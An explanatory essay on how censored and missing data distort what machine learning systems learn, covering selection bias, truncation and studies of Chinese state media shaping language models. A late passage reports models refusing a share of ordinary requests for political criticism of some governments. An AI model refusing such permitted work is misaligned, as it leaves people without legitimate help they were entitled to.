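# How Censored Data Sources Distort What Machine Learning Systems Learn

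## What censored data is and when it misleads a learner

Machine learning systems learn from records, such as posts, medical histories, loan repayments or people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. Censored data, in the broadest sense, is data with records or parts of records missing for a reason connected with their content. A government may have ordered the removal, a patient may have died before the study opened, or the system itself may have rejected a loan applicant, so that nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid. In everyday speech, censorship means the deliberate suppression of unwelcome material. In statistics, an observation is censored when some limit cuts it off, whether or not anyone intended it. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023), a study of lending and similar systems, distinguishes the two senses in a footnote.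 The arithmetic is the same in both, because it depends on which records are missing and not on anyone's motive.

Suppose people write 1,000 posts about a new tax, half critical and half favourable. A censor deletes 80% of the critical posts and none of the favourable ones. A system that learns public opinion from the remaining 100 critical and 500 favourable posts estimates criticism at 100 out of 600, or 16.7%, when the true figure is 50%.

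Collecting more posts from the same platform would make the estimate much more precise but would not reduce the error caused by censorship. With 600 posts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 13.7% to 19.6%. With 60,000 posts and the same rate of censorship, it runs from 16.4% to 17.0%.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact identity for the error of an average that someone computes from a partial record of a population:

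error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a member's value and whether the data includes that member, f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the values. For the posts, ρ is −0.82, f is 0.6 and σ is 0.5, so the formula gives −0.33, the gap between 16.7% and 50%. The formula does not include the absolute number of posts. Meng summarizes the danger as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

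A correlation of −0.82 requires heavy censorship, but much weaker correlations can badly distort estimates in large populations. In survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, estimate his support no better than a random sample of about 400. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern using an outside benchmark in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. In April 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was less accurate than a random sample of ten would have been, and in May it overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of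 addresses, was off by 4.2 points by mid-May, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Nobody had deleted anything from the large survey, but it sampled only active Facebook users, and some of them were more willing to answer than others.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses the econometric term "identification problems" for difficulties that survive any increase in sample size. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would settle it. In the example, the true share of critical posts is not identified. If the learner knows only that the censor deletes some critical posts and no favourable ones, every true share from 16.7% to just under 100% fits the data it receives. Dominitz and Manski point out that adding survey respondents at the same response rate does not reduce such a problem.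 Only a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing part can reduce it. This holds for a learner of any ability, unless it can bring in knowledge from elsewhere.

### Censored values and truncated data

Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies at or beyond some limit. For example, if a shop sells its last forty umbrellas by noon, demand that day was at least forty. Data is truncated when some records are missing entirely, so that even the number of missing records is unknown.

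*Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) illustrates truncation with a follow-up study of heart transplants that opens three years after the operations. Patients who died in those three years cannot enrol, so the data is truncated by the very outcome being studied. A patient who enrols and later loses touch with the clinic would instead be censored, since the researchers still know that he or she lived at least until the last visit. A standard survival model that treats the enrolled patients as if they were everyone substantially overestimates how long the transplant will last for some patients. A version that accounts for the truncation recovers the true coefficients.

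*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018) distinguishes censoring, where the analyst knows what fraction of the sample is hidden, from truncation, where the analyst does not. If a platform leaves a notice in place of each deleted post, for example, the learner may know that 400 of 1,000 posts are gone. If 100 of the remaining 600 are critical, the true share of criticism must lie between 10%, if every deleted post was favourable, and 50%, if every one was critical. Without the notices, the learner could mistake the 600 posts for the complete set.

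Truncation is an old problem. In 1760, Daniel Bernoulli used data on smallpox survivors to estimate how much life expectancy would rise without the disease. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) recounts this history and describes truncation as still poorly understood when the analyst does not know which region of the data was kept. Deliberate censorship will often create this situation, since a censor has little reason to publish the rule for what was removed.

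### The selection function and the odds rule

Each record has features x that the learner can use, such as the region a post comes from, and an outcome y that it should predict, here whether the post is critical. The selection function s(x, y) is the probability that a record with features x and outcome y stays in the data. In the example, it is 0.2 for critical posts and 1 for favourable ones.

Let p(x, y) be the true share of records of each kind. The share that both exist and survive is p(x, y)s(x, y). Once anything has gone, these products add up to less than one, and dividing each by their total turns them back into shares. The learner therefore works from a different distribution, q:

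q(x, y) = p(x, y) s(x, y) / Σ p(x′, y′) s(x′, y′)

where the sum runs over every kind of record. For the posts the total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and the critical share is 0.1/0.6, the 16.7% from before.

With only two outcomes there is a shorter route. Take records with the same x and divide the observed share of y = 1 by the observed share of y = 0. The total cancels and leaves

q(1 | x) / q(0 | x) = [p(1 | x) / p(0 | x)] × [s(x, 1) / s(x, 0)]

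The observed odds equal the true odds times the ratio of the retention rates. If that ratio is 1 to 5, true odds of 1 to 1 become observed odds of 1 to 5, or one post in six.

For a given true share of critical posts, the share left after censorship depends only on the survival rate of critical posts divided by that of favourable ones. If half of all posts are critical, deleting 90% of the critical posts and half of the favourable ones leaves a critical share of 16.7%. Deleting 80% of the critical posts and no favourable ones gives the same share, though more posts remain. In both cases the ratio is 0.2. At that ratio, a true share of 10% appears as 2.2%, and a true share of 90% appears as 64.3%.

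The distorted estimate does practical harm when a system acts on it. In machine learning, a policy is the rule, here learned from data, that a system uses to choose what to do or say in each situation. Suppose the policy of a ministry's system is to send a measure back for review whenever it estimates criticism above 50%. Under this censor, the system will not send back any measure whose true level of criticism is between 50% and 83.3%.

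### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Since the selection function s decides the outcome, it is natural to classify missing data by what s depends on. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. The classification that grew out of that paper is still standard in machine learning, and *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026) restates it. Data is missing completely at random when the loss does not depend on the data. It is missing at random when the loss depends only on things the analyst has observed. It is missing not at random when the loss depends on the unseen value itself, even after accounting for everything observed.

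The names are unfortunate, because "missing at random" allows the loss to follow a strong pattern, and even specialists have used them inconsistently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that Rubin's paper never mentions "missing completely at random", and that later writers used "missing at random" for two different conditions, one about the gaps that occurred and one about every pattern of gaps that might have occurred. They recount an exchange of letters in which two statisticians disagreed over whether a data set with no gaps was missing at random, though each was right by his own definition.

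The 1,000 posts can illustrate each class. Suppose half come from the north of the country, where 80% of posts are critical, and half from the south, where 20% are. Each cause in the table destroys the text of 400 posts. The figures for the disk fault are averages, since the actual numbers will vary slightly by chance.

| Cause of the loss | Class | Criticism in the north | Criticism in the south | Criticism overall |
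|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the truth) | – | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A disk fault wipes 40% of all posts | Completely at random | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A power cut in the north wipes 80% of northern posts | At random, given the region | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| A censor deletes 80% of critical posts | Not at random | 44.4% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

The disk fault only reduces precision. Much the same holds for systems that learn by acting. *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship* (Guinet, Amin and Jaillet, 2023) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of several actions and sometimes never receives the result. The chance of losing a result depends only on the action. The paper's guarantee is roughly the one for a problem with more actions, so ten actions whose results arrive half the time behave like twenty. The learner needs longer, but the missing results do not lead it to a wrong answer.

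After the power cut, the overall figure is wrong because the surviving posts are mostly southern, but the figure within each region is right. If the platform's log still shows where all 1,000 posts came from, the learner can average 80% and 20% with equal weights and get back to 50%. No similar correction works on the posts the censor left without outside knowledge, because the figures are wrong in both regions. The learner also can't always tell which situation it is in. Carpenter and Smuk (2021) stress in *Missing data* that no one can definitively distinguish "at random" from "not at random" using the data alone, because the test would need the missing values.

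### Removal that depends only on x

Whenever s depends on x and not on y, as in the power cut, the two retention rates in the odds rule are equal, so they cancel and the observed odds at each x are the true odds. The same cancellation works for any number of outcomes: q(y | x) = p(y | x)s(x)/s(x) = p(y | x). A model that predicts y from x can therefore learn the right relation even from data with a badly skewed mix of x. Machine learning researchers call a change in only the mix of inputs covariate shift, and *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) notes that it makes the correction much easier.

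The cancellation divides by s(x), so s(x) must be greater than zero. This condition, called coverage, means that every kind of case that matters must have some chance of appearing in the data. Selection can make a kind of record rarer or remove it entirely. If the power cut had wiped every northern post, a model would have to extrapolate from southern posts to make predictions about northern ones, and it might predict 20% where the true figure is 80%.

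Even with coverage, a model can be too simple to benefit from it. A model that fits one number to the whole country gets 30% after the power cut, however many posts it receives, because a single number has to average over the mix. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, tested this on Adult, a public benchmark of real records. She built training sets in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people, then measured errors on the full, unskewed test set. As the training set grew, logistic regression, which models p(y | x) directly, became as accurate as the same method trained on unbiased data. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent once the outcome is fixed, got worse with more data. A support vector machine, which chooses a boundary partly by summing errors over all examples, improved but never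 matched its unbiased counterpart. Decision trees did very well, contrary to her analysis, and she only partly explained why.

The remaining problem is too little data. After the power cut, the north has 100 posts, so its 80% estimate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The south has 500 posts and a margin of about 3.5 points. Where s(x) is small, the estimate is right on average but may be useless in a particular case.

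All of this assumes that x contains whatever drove the removal, so whether data is missing at random depends partly on what else was recorded. Zadrozny's example is a doctor who decides which patients receive a treatment. A model of the side effects must include the facts the doctor used, even if they have no direct bearing on side effects. Similarly, if the post data omits the region, the power cut becomes removal that depends on y. The power cut spared 36% of all critical posts and 84% of all favourable ones, a ratio of 0.43, and the odds rule returns the wrong overall figure of 30%.

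### Removal that depends on y

When the outcome y affects which data is retained, the ratio in the odds rule differs from one, and the relation between x and y is distorted in the retained data. The extent of the distortion depends on whether x also affects retention.

The censor in the table deletes critical posts at the same rate everywhere. The odds of criticism fall from 4 to 0.8 in the north and from 0.25 to 0.05 in the south, so the data understate criticism in both regions, but northern odds remain sixteen times southern odds. Carpenter and Smuk derive this for logistic regression, where removal that depends on y alone biases the constant term and leaves the other coefficients unbiased. Medical researchers rely on the same result in case-control studies, which deliberately include far more sick people than a random sample would. A system that only has to rank regions by discontent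 could still do so correctly under this kind of censorship, but one that has to estimate the amount of discontent could not. This protection is specific to odds, and in ordinary linear regression, removal that depends on y biases every coefficient.

The protection also disappears when the censor treats places differently. If he deletes 80% of critical posts in the north and none in the south, the remaining posts are 44.4% critical in the north and 20% critical in the south, and the sixteenfold difference in odds shrinks to about threefold. Real censors have such priorities, so uniform deletion is probably the exception. When removal depends on both x and y, Zadrozny concludes that the learner "cannot hope to learn" the relation from the selected sample unless it also has the variables that controlled the selection.

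### Where suppression enters

Information can be lost at several points between an event and a trained system. The earliest is before collection, when no record is created because, for example, a person who fears punishment does not write a post or a household does not answer a survey. Dominitz and Manski cite a response rate of 67.1% for the US Current Population Survey in July 2025, down from close to 90% a decade earlier, and rates below 2% for recent American election polls.

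During collection and filtering, the record exists but somebody removes or withholds it. The censor of the 1,000 posts does this, as do a publisher who blocks web crawlers and a model developer who removes a subject from the training text.

A system's own decisions can also remove data. A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it lends to, and researchers call such outcomes selective labels. The selection function then depends on the model's earlier predictions, so an error in one round affects which data the next round contains. Operational limits, such as a shop's stock or a cap on the length of a training run, similarly cut off values.

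Many systems learn from a reward or human rating attached to each action, and suppression can affect this feedback even when the rest of the record is complete. The reward may be missing, or the rater may see only part of the work. An attacker with access to a training set can also delete chosen records to change what the system learns.

How much we can know about s varies considerably between these points. A lender can log the rule it used to accept applicants, and a developer can keep a copy of its filter, but no one has a list of the posts that people decided not to write.

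### False data and refusals

Suppression differs from falsification, although the two can produce the same number. The censor had to delete 400 critical posts to bring measured criticism down to 16.7%. A propagandist could reach the same figure by adding 2,000 fake favourable posts to the original 1,000. All 500 genuine critical posts would still be in the data, so an analyst who could recognise the fakes could undo the harm. Deletion is harder to correct because the missing posts are no longer there to inspect.

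Altering records distorts data differently from deleting them. *How to be fair?* (2024) separates label bias, in which someone changes the recorded outcome, from selection bias, and proves that under label bias the observed probability is a linear function of the true one. If a censor relabelled 80% of critical posts as favourable, the critical share would fall to a fifth of its true value, from 50% to 10% or from 90% to 18%. If the censor deleted those posts instead, the shares would be 16.7% and 64.3%. In practice, suppression and false data can be hard to separate, since a frightened citizen may write nothing, which is suppression, or write praise, which is false data. Meng's identity covers only the silence, because it assumes the recorded values are correct.

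A language model can refuse to answer a question even when no data is missing from its training set. For example, a developer can train a model on all 1,000 posts and then train it to decline questions about the tax. A model trained on only the surviving 600 may answer such a question readily, giving a figure of 16.7%.

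## Government censorship of the text that language models learn from

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the open web. A government that controls what its citizens publish can therefore affect what a model learns in their language, even if the developer is abroad and has never dealt with that government. Most of the direct evidence concerns China, which strictly controls its media and produces an enormous amount of online text.

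### How a state changes a corpus

A state can also censor text before it is published, rather than deleting it afterward as with the 1,000 posts. The Chinese search company Baidu reviews every edit to its online encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, before publishing it, and requires editors to register under their real names. Articles on national leaders, other political figures and the military may cite only government outlets such as the news agency Xinhua. For *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts tried to create entries on the "June Fourth Movement", the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and on Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders. The site immediately returned an error. A copy of the encyclopedia later made for training contains no trace of such attempts. The data is truncated, and without an internal list nobody can say how many articles are missing because of censorship.

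Blocking a website can change what it contains, even though the block deletes nothing. For some years China blocked only individual political pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia. In 2015 Wikipedia made encryption compulsory, so the authorities could no longer see which page a reader had requested, and on 19 May they blocked the entire Chinese edition. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that this reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day.

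Censorship in China has reduced writing by people over whom the Chinese state had no authority. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, studied an earlier block of Chinese Wikipedia and found that contributors who lived outside the blocked area reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. Zhang and Zhu attribute the fall to the shrinking of the site's community, because contributors value having a large community around their work. Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia that stayed open to mainland readers, had 16 million entries by 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts suggest that this difference in size is one reason researchers increasingly train models on Baidu Baike.

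In *Margaret Roberts & Jeffrey Ding on Censorship's Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded Center for the Governance of AI talk about the same study, Roberts calls deletion and blocking "friction". She contrasts them with "fear", the threats and laws that lead people to censor themselves, and "flooding", the coordinated addition of text. Flooding leaves the most evidence and fear the least, because self-censored text is never written. Chinese party and commercial newspapers print articles that central authorities script, and other sites copy the wording. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *State media control influences large language models* that state-owned outlets often let anyone read their articles for free, which makes them easier for web crawlers to collect, while many independent publishers use paywalls.

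China also regulates training data directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to use data from lawful sources and to improve its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. They also require the services' output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the subversion of state power. Companies are responsible for their models' output, so they have a reason to remove text that might lead to a forbidden answer, even though the provision on training data does not require them to delete political criticism. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Among other things, it targeted lax control of training data, including failure to regularly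 find and remove material that broke the rules.

These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. Pan and Xu have compared the models behind these services with foreign ones. A developer elsewhere can ignore the rules, but if it trains a model on Chinese web pages, it is still using text shaped by friction, fear and flooding.

### Word associations in two encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts were the first to test directly whether this kind of censorship affects language technology. They studied word vectors, then a common starting point for text-processing systems. A word vector is a list of numbers (300 in this study) that an algorithm assigns to a word so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Other researchers had already trained vectors on Baidu Baike and on Chinese Wikipedia with the same algorithm, so differences between the two sets should come from the text.

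The test measures whether a political word lies closer to positive or to negative words. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a target word t, a set A of positive words and a set B of negative ones, the score is

s(t, A, B) = mean of cos(t, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(t, b) over all b in B

Suppose "election" has an average cosine of 0.25 with words for stability and 0.15 with words for chaos. Its score is then 0.10, a slightly positive association. Yang and Roberts computed such scores for groups of related words in both encyclopedias and compared the groups:

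effect size = (mean score in Baidu Baike − mean score in Wikipedia) / standard deviation of the scores

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To see whether chance could explain a difference, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the vectors between the two encyclopedias and counted how often the shuffled data gave a more extreme result.

Yang and Roberts used two lists of positive and negative words. One came from research on Chinese propaganda and contrasted stability and prosperity with chaos and decline. The other was a general Chinese dictionary of approving and disapproving words. They expected Baidu Baike to be less favourable than Wikipedia to democratic ideas, collective action and people the party denounces, and more favourable to the rest. In the table, a negative number means the association is less favourable in Baidu Baike. Brackets mark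 results where the shuffling test did not clearly support the expected difference (a p-value above 0.05).

| Group of target words | Propaganda list | General list |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | (0.06) |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | (−0.27) | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | (−0.09) |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | (0.09) | 0.73 |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
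| Historical events involving the party | (0.14) | 0.27 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | (0.50) |

The difference is largest and most consistent for the party itself. The results for freedom and collective action depend on which list of words is used. Baidu Baike associates both more closely with chaos and decline than Wikipedia does, but not with disapproving words in general. When Yang and Roberts replaced the vectors from Baidu Baike, which volunteers edit, with vectors from the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, most of the differences from Wikipedia were similar in size.

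### Errors that overall accuracy does not reveal

Yang and Roberts then used the vectors to classify news headlines as positive or negative. They trained three kinds of classifier on the same 2,642 hand-labelled headlines and tested them on other headlines that contained the political words. Within each kind of classifier, only the source of the word vectors varied.

Overall accuracy barely changed. The best classifier, a small neural network, labelled 82.8% of headlines correctly with the Baidu Baike vectors and 81.6% with the Wikipedia vectors. The other two classifiers were also more accurate with the Baidu Baike vectors, by about half a percentage point.

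The errors on political topics did differ. With the simplest classifier, Naive Bayes, the Baidu Baike vectors lowered the predicted score for headlines about freedom by 0.13 relative to the Wikipedia vectors. Roberts scored a negative headline as −1 and a positive one as +1, so the drop equals a net six or seven headlines in every hundred changing from positive to negative. With the neural network, the score fell by 0.04, or about two headlines in every hundred. Scores for headlines about people the party praises rose by 0.06 with all three classifiers. Yang and Roberts found no reliable difference for headlines about social control and surveillance, even though the word associations had differed.

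One of the headlines reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan did. Human readers and the classifier with Wikipedia vectors labelled it positive, but the classifier with Baidu Baike vectors labelled it negative. The Wikipedia vectors caused errors in the opposite direction. For example, the classifier using them labelled a headline about whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture" as positive, though human readers had labelled it negative.

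A developer who chose between the two sets of vectors by overall accuracy would pick the Baidu Baike set, with no warning of the political difference. Systems that recommend news or trade shares based on headlines use this type of classifier, so the effect could reach products with no political purpose. But the effect was modest in the best classifier, and Yang and Roberts did not study any deployed product.

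### Dissidents who almost disappear from the text

The last row of the word-association table shows mixed results for people the party denounces, such as activists and dissidents. They should look worse in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, and they do on the propaganda list (−0.91), but they look better on the general list (0.50). The comparison between the *People's Daily* and Wikipedia was also inconclusive, with effects of 0.44 and −0.06.

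Yang and Roberts think the censored text contains too little about these people for any stable association to form. A word's vector depends on the contexts in which the word appears, so a few chance mentions can determine the vector of a rare name. Yang and Roberts counted the pages that link to each of 18 such people. Although Chinese Wikipedia is a sixteenth the size of Baidu Baike, it had more links for two-thirds of them.

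When a censor deletes everything about a dissident, both friendly and hostile, the training text no longer covers him, and a model has nothing from which to learn a positive or negative association. Jeffrey Ding, the discussant at Roberts's talk, asked why anyone should expect people and events to look bad in a corpus from which they have been erased, and the figures support his doubt.

Erasure may also cause problems for the state. Roberts pointed out that a content-moderation system trained on text without any forbidden topics could have trouble recognising them. A government that used such systems to monitor public opinion could also misread it, she said. She presented the first problem as an expectation that she and Yang had not yet tested.

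### Official text in the training data of large models

Current language models learn from far more text than two encyclopedias. Waight and colleagues, including Yang and Roberts, ran six studies to trace Chinese state media from public training data to the answers of commercial models. They define "state-coordinated media" as text the state has scripted or curated. Their collection has 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier study traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

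The first study looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training set built from web crawls. The researchers counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs near the threshold, and one judged that 85.6% involved copying while the other judged that 94.8% did. About 189 million Chinese documents were searched, and 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

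The paper reports that matches with state-coordinated text outnumbered matches with Wikipedia text by 12 to 1 when the same method was used to search for both. Matches with state-coordinated text also outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own web domain by about 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because it sets copies from anywhere on the web against the pages of a single site.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave the other 88% in the training data.

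The training data of commercial models, unlike CulturaX, is not public, so for the second study the researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state-coordinated media. They gave models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether they produced something close to the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web, even though the wording of the official phrases was, if anything, less predictable. The models had therefore very probably seen this text in training, but memorisation alone does not show whether the text affects their answers to other questions.

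The third study addressed that by changing the training data. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics from the same years, or a random sample of CulturaX without the matched documents. All versions were then trained on the same English data to follow instructions. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether their answers about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

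If the added text had no effect, the altered model would win half of these comparisons. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is not an autocracy but a democracy, while the version trained on the same amount of ordinary web text still answered that it is autocratic.

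This is the best causal evidence in the paper, because the researchers controlled what went into the model. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to commercial systems. The articles were added last, and the researchers warn in their Good Authority summary, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, that models are more likely to be influenced by recently added documents. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to offset the new articles. The researchers repeated the experiment with the later Llama 3.1 and report it in the paper's supplement.

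### The same question in two languages

Scripted news changed Llama 2's answers most in Chinese and less in languages that share few characters with it. If commercial models learned from the same material, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this prediction.

In a preregistered comparison, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When a language model judged answers to a somewhat different set of questions, it rated the Chinese version more favourable in 72.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5,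 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger of each company's two models had the higher percentage.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real people. It used 822 prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The difference between languages remained. In a separate sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, 30% sought information or opinions, and half asked for help in producing text, such as school essays or work documents. Favourable wording may therefore reach people who read these texts but have never used a chatbot.

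The sixth study extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. A country's own media therefore probably supply much of the political text in that language, but the condition excludes widely shared languages such as Arabic and Spanish. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in both English and the national language, and compared the results with the country's press freedom score. The less free the press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the one in English. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the national language.

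All of these commercial models were old by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated three of the studies with models from 2026. According to the project's *Model Audit* page, they put 828 questions in English and Chinese to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a panel of six models judged the answers. All nine still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 and China.

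Two changes in method affect how these later results compare with the first ones. One is that the researchers now leave out any question that a model refused in either language. According to the *Cross-National Audit* page, this removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If a model tends to refuse the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones don't represent the full set.

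The other change, according to Messing, is that newer models complete far more memorised phrases. However, the *Memorization Evidence* page explains that only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, so part of the increase may come from that instruction. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within a single model avoids this problem, and models still complete the official phrases at least as well as the ordinary ones.

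A model can also have a strong slant even when its answers differ little between languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of pairs, because the English answers were already very favourable. The *Cross-Model Audit* page therefore compares models within the same language. On that measure, V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

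### Other explanations for the gap

Several simpler explanations for these results fail. The effect doesn't appear in questions about Britain or the United States, as it would if Chinese answers were more positive about everything. Translation might add a favourable tone, but judges saw each pair in both languages and the result held. Language models make errors as judges, but human raters found the same pattern in the fourth study, and a statistical correction based on human labels barely changed the estimates.

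The possibility that the models simply reflect what people in China think is harder to rule out. Many Chinese writers may sincerely approve of their government, and their text would make a model more favourable even without censorship. Yang and Roberts addressed a version of this objection with a survey of about 1,000 people in mainland China. For each political word, respondents chose between the closest descriptive word in Baidu Baike and the closest in Wikipedia. Neither encyclopedia matched their choices better overall. This is notable because fear should have pushed respondents towards the official associations, which would have favoured Baidu Baike. However, the survey covered only word associations, and nobody has done the equivalent for the answers of large models.

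The 37-country study helps answer the same objection by showing that models do not favour every country in its own language. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and more democratic, and their citizens may write about politics differently for reasons other than censorship. Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational and rely on the China studies to explain the mechanism.

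The comparisons also have no neutral baseline. When an English answer is more critical of China than the Chinese one, either answer could be distorted, or both. In the cross-national study, the pattern held for most models when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the reference language, so it does not depend on anything peculiar to English. Because the judges only pick the more favourable answer, a figure of 75% or 88% measures how often the answers differ in that direction, not how far apart they are.

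Commercial models also go through post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model to answer, refuse and behave in chosen ways. A company could post-train its models differently in different languages, or train them to be cautious about certain governments. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a test in which post-training seems a likely cause of the results. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten models for political criticism of ten countries' governments, using identical prompts sent from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about countries with freer ones.

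Missing training text is a poor explanation for those refusals. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, while Gemini 3 Pro refused four out of five requests for protest flyers about Thailand's king. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand or Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The model had evidently learned about the laws, and its developer's choices probably determined how it responded. By contrast, post-training cannot explain the differences in the third study, because every version of Llama 2 received identical instruction training.

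Together, the six studies make it likely that state control of the media affects what commercial models say about politics. Waight and colleagues concede that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that their account best fits all six. That argument is reasonable for state control as a whole, but the case that deletion in particular affects the models is much weaker.

### Separating deletion from addition

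The first two studies counted official text but could not count what was missing. The third added official text to a model and removed nothing. The language comparisons measure the combined effect of everything a state does to its media. Deletion and addition can distort a corpus by the same amount, so a more favourable answer in Chinese could result from either.

The ordinary web text in the third study also made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government, even though it contained no matched official documents. The experiment cannot show whether this happened because censors had removed some of the criticism from the text, because official wording had spread in forms too loose for the matching method to catch, or because Chinese writers are simply more favourable to the government.

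The result for dissidents is still the best sign of removal. Flooding would make them look bad but leave plenty of text about them. Yang and Roberts found that Baidu Baike had fewer links to most of them than Chinese-language Wikipedia, despite being 16 times as large, and that their associations in Baidu Baike were too unstable to interpret. Removal would produce both results. The comparison is imperfect because the two encyclopedias differ in their editors and rules as well as in censorship. Yang and Roberts regard Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but it had also lost many of its writers because of the block.

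At Roberts's talk, Ding suggested a cleaner test, which would train one model on all the posts that appeared on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, during some period, and another on only the posts that survived censorship. The models' training data would then differ only in the deleted posts. Roberts welcomed the idea. Researchers studying censorship have collected such posts before the censors reached them.

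The test would need two more training sets. In the example of 1,000 posts about the tax, the censored set has 600 posts, of which 100 are critical. A model trained on it might do worse simply because it has less text, so it should be compared with a model trained on a random 600 of the original posts, of which about 300 would be critical. Any difference between the two would then come from which posts the censor chose. Another model could learn from all 1,000 posts plus 2,000 official ones. Critical posts would again make up 16.7% of the set, but all 500 would still be there. If this model could explain the critics' arguments and the one trained on the censored set could not, deletion would have done damage that flooding does not. Every model would need the same post-training and several training runs, so that researchers do not mistake chance differences between runs for effects of censorship.

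Even this experiment would cover only deletion after publication. People who posted on Weibo knew that censors would read their posts, so whatever they decided not to write would be missing from every version, including the complete set.

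## Text removed by model developers or withheld by publishers

Model developers can study their own removals far more closely than outsiders can study a government's. Developers start with a crawl of the web and use their own rules to discard most of it before pretraining, so they know the selection function for all the text they collected. They know less about the text that publishers withheld, though publishers usually post their rules for crawlers publicly.

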